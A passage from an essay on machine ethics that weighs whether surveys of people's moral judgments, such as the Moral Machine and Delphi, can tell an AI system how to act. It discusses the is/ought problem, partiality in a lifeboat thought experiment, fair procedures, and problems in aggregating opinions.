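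Developers who want to know how people think a system should behave would do best to ask about the engineers' decision, since that is the decision developers themselves are making. They should also ask separately whether an action is permissible and whether it should happen. Of the 333 participants who called the sacrifice impermissible, 89 still thought it should happen.

The wording could matter even more for partiality. "Would you save your brother or two strangers?" asks raters about their own family, while "How should engineers train a lifeboat system to choose between one person's brother and two other people?" asks them to set a rule for people they don't know. The experiment does not show how far the answers would differ, because all the miners in it were strangers. But most participants in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status when given that option,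 and people who favour their own brothers may well want a public machine to ignore family ties.

### What judgments can show about right and wrong

Better questions would tell developers more accurately what people think, but several critics object that what people think can never show what a system ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate this with the deliberately bad argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The premise only describes how people behave, so no conclusion about how they ought to behave can follow from it. Philosophers call this mistake deriving an "ought" from an "is".

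The argument for copying raters avoids the mistake because its first and third premises already concern what should happen. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider a similar repair, adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences and values. They accept that this makes the argument formally valid but reject the premise as false, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Developers could keep such behaviour out of the training data, but then the machine's ethics would come from the developers' own principles, which they ought to state and justify.

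They apply this to the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas did not mention race. Including race might have built racial prejudice into cars, but leaving it out was also an ethical choice. Filtering raters' partiality involves the same kind of choice. A developer who removes raters' preference for their own ethnic group but keeps their preference for siblings has decided which kind of partiality is acceptable, and can't cite the raters as the authority for that decision.

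Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would give surveys a smaller role. They would use ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to establish whether it meets them. For example, if a principle allowed a private assistant to favour its user only where other people had agreed to such arrangements, a survey could show whether they had.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using dilemmas to score machines. Philosophers vary a dilemma's details until people's reactions change, then try to explain why. The result is a conditional claim that if you have certain intuitions, a particular factor accounts for them. A dilemma has no right answer by design, so a model that matches 90% of people's answers has predicted opinion well but has not passed a test of ethics.

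Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to a right answer, and that survey data measure it. LaCroix grants this but, like Clausen and colleagues, objects that researchers often present agreement with people as something more. One worry is that a manufacturer could advertise a car as "ethical" because it agrees with the average respondent, without telling buyers that this was the standard.

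Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the mean can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions can't be settled by measurement. Societies have abandoned widely shared prejudices through argument and dissent, whereas averaging would have preserved them. A model fitted to today's judgments relies on the majority's views but gives nobody a chance to argue back, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

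### How Delphi's makers reply

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it. The World Values Survey has reported the most common moral views in many countries since 1981, and nobody takes its organisers to be telling people what to believe. Jiang and colleagues say that any claim that people should follow Delphi's answers would need further argument, which they do not offer. They also oppose using the system to make real decisions.

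This is a good defence of a research tool, though Delphi's outputs weaken it. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference between description and prescription by contrasting "people think abandoning babies is bad" with "abandoning babies is bad", and Delphi's answers take the second form. The defence would not help the developer of a lifeboat system, because a machine that sends the boat to one group has acted on the opinion it learned.

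Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgments cannot yield a coherent moral standard. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because only a finished moral theory has to be consistent, and much of moral philosophy consists of working from inconsistent intuitions towards consistent principles. They seem right, but that work involves having reasons to revise some judgments and give up others, and fitting a model to the judgments does not supply those reasons.

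The later article *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more positive case for learning from many people's judgments, because doing so reduces how much researchers rely on their own values. A small team that writes rules for everyone has to decide which principles deserve consideration. But the article accepts that a model will pick up prejudices that its raters share. It follows Rawls, who came to think that moral theory must work "from both ends", with principles of justice and common opinion each correcting the other.

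An earlier test of Delphi shows how developers can use a principle to correct a model. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and asked Delphi whether each group has each right. Delphi failed to agree in 1.3% of cases overall, and in about 6% for groups defined by wealth and social standing, such as poor and homeless people. The researchers counted every such answer as an error without asking whether raters agreed with it. Developers could treat partiality the same way. They could let raters' judgments shape a chatbot's advice about family duties, but rule out any preference between nationalities whatever the raters think.

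### Fair procedures

Another response to disagreement is to have AI systems follow principles that come out of fair processes, as Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on joint work with Keeling. He criticises two popular goals for AI systems, matching people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He argues that both leave too much open when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable.

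This avoids deriving an "ought" from an "is", because a principle's authority comes from the fairness of the process, not from how many people already hold it. It also replaces the second premise of the argument for copying raters. People would have their say by proposing principles and answering objections, knowing what the principles are for, instead of by labelling cases for pay.

On the island, a defender of the second rule would have to justify it to the tourists, who are unlikely to be persuaded by "You come last because you are not like us." But islanders and tourists might well agree that anyone may rescue their own family with their own boat and that the public lifeboat must go wherever it can save the most people. Partialists and impartialists could both accept that arrangement, for different reasons.

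A fair process can't be neutral about everything. Someone has to decide whether tourists may take part, whether silence counts as consent, and what happens when no principle satisfies everyone. Giving all parties an equal voice is also an impartial idea, so a strict partialist might reject it. Many partialists would not, because a person can favour their own children at home and still think public rules should treat all children alike.

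### Who is asked, how, and how the answers combine

The third premise of the original argument holds only if a fair aggregate exists for the system to follow. Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view. To get one, designers must decide whose views to include (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

On the island, each decision can change where the lifeboat goes. Suppose islanders and tourists each value one member of their own group as much as three members of the other. If only islanders have standing, the exchange rate is three tourists to one islander. Including the tourists changes that rate. Asking both groups how engineers should train the boat might also change it, if the question led them to say that everyone counts equally.

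Aggregation can go wrong even with equal numbers of raters from each group. In tourists per islander, the two rates are 3 and 1/3, which average about 1.7, so islanders seem to count for more. In islanders per tourist, the rates are 1/3 and 3, which have the same average, so tourists seem to count for more. The same opinions therefore favour whichever group's value the developer measures in terms of the other. Averaging the logarithms of the rates removes the contradiction and values both groups equally, but choosing that method because its result seems fair is a moral judgment.

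Baum and Slavkovik (2025) also argue, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that combining people's opinions does not remove the need to weigh moral considerations against each other, but moves that weighing somewhere else, often where nobody can see it. A developer who recruits only islanders as raters may get the same result as one who writes "one islander counts for three tourists" into a program, but without having to state that weighting or defend it.

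These decisions also give people a reason to interfere with the inputs. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum warns that people could bias an AI by changing the values of the society it learns from. For instance, a hotel chain might campaign to make islanders more sympathetic to tourists. According to a summary by GCRI, the institute where he works, the most extreme methods would change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Some attempts to change people's values are good, as campaigns against slavery were, so developers can't ignore every deliberate change. They would need an ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and taking that standard from the aggregate would mean relying on the opinions in dispute.
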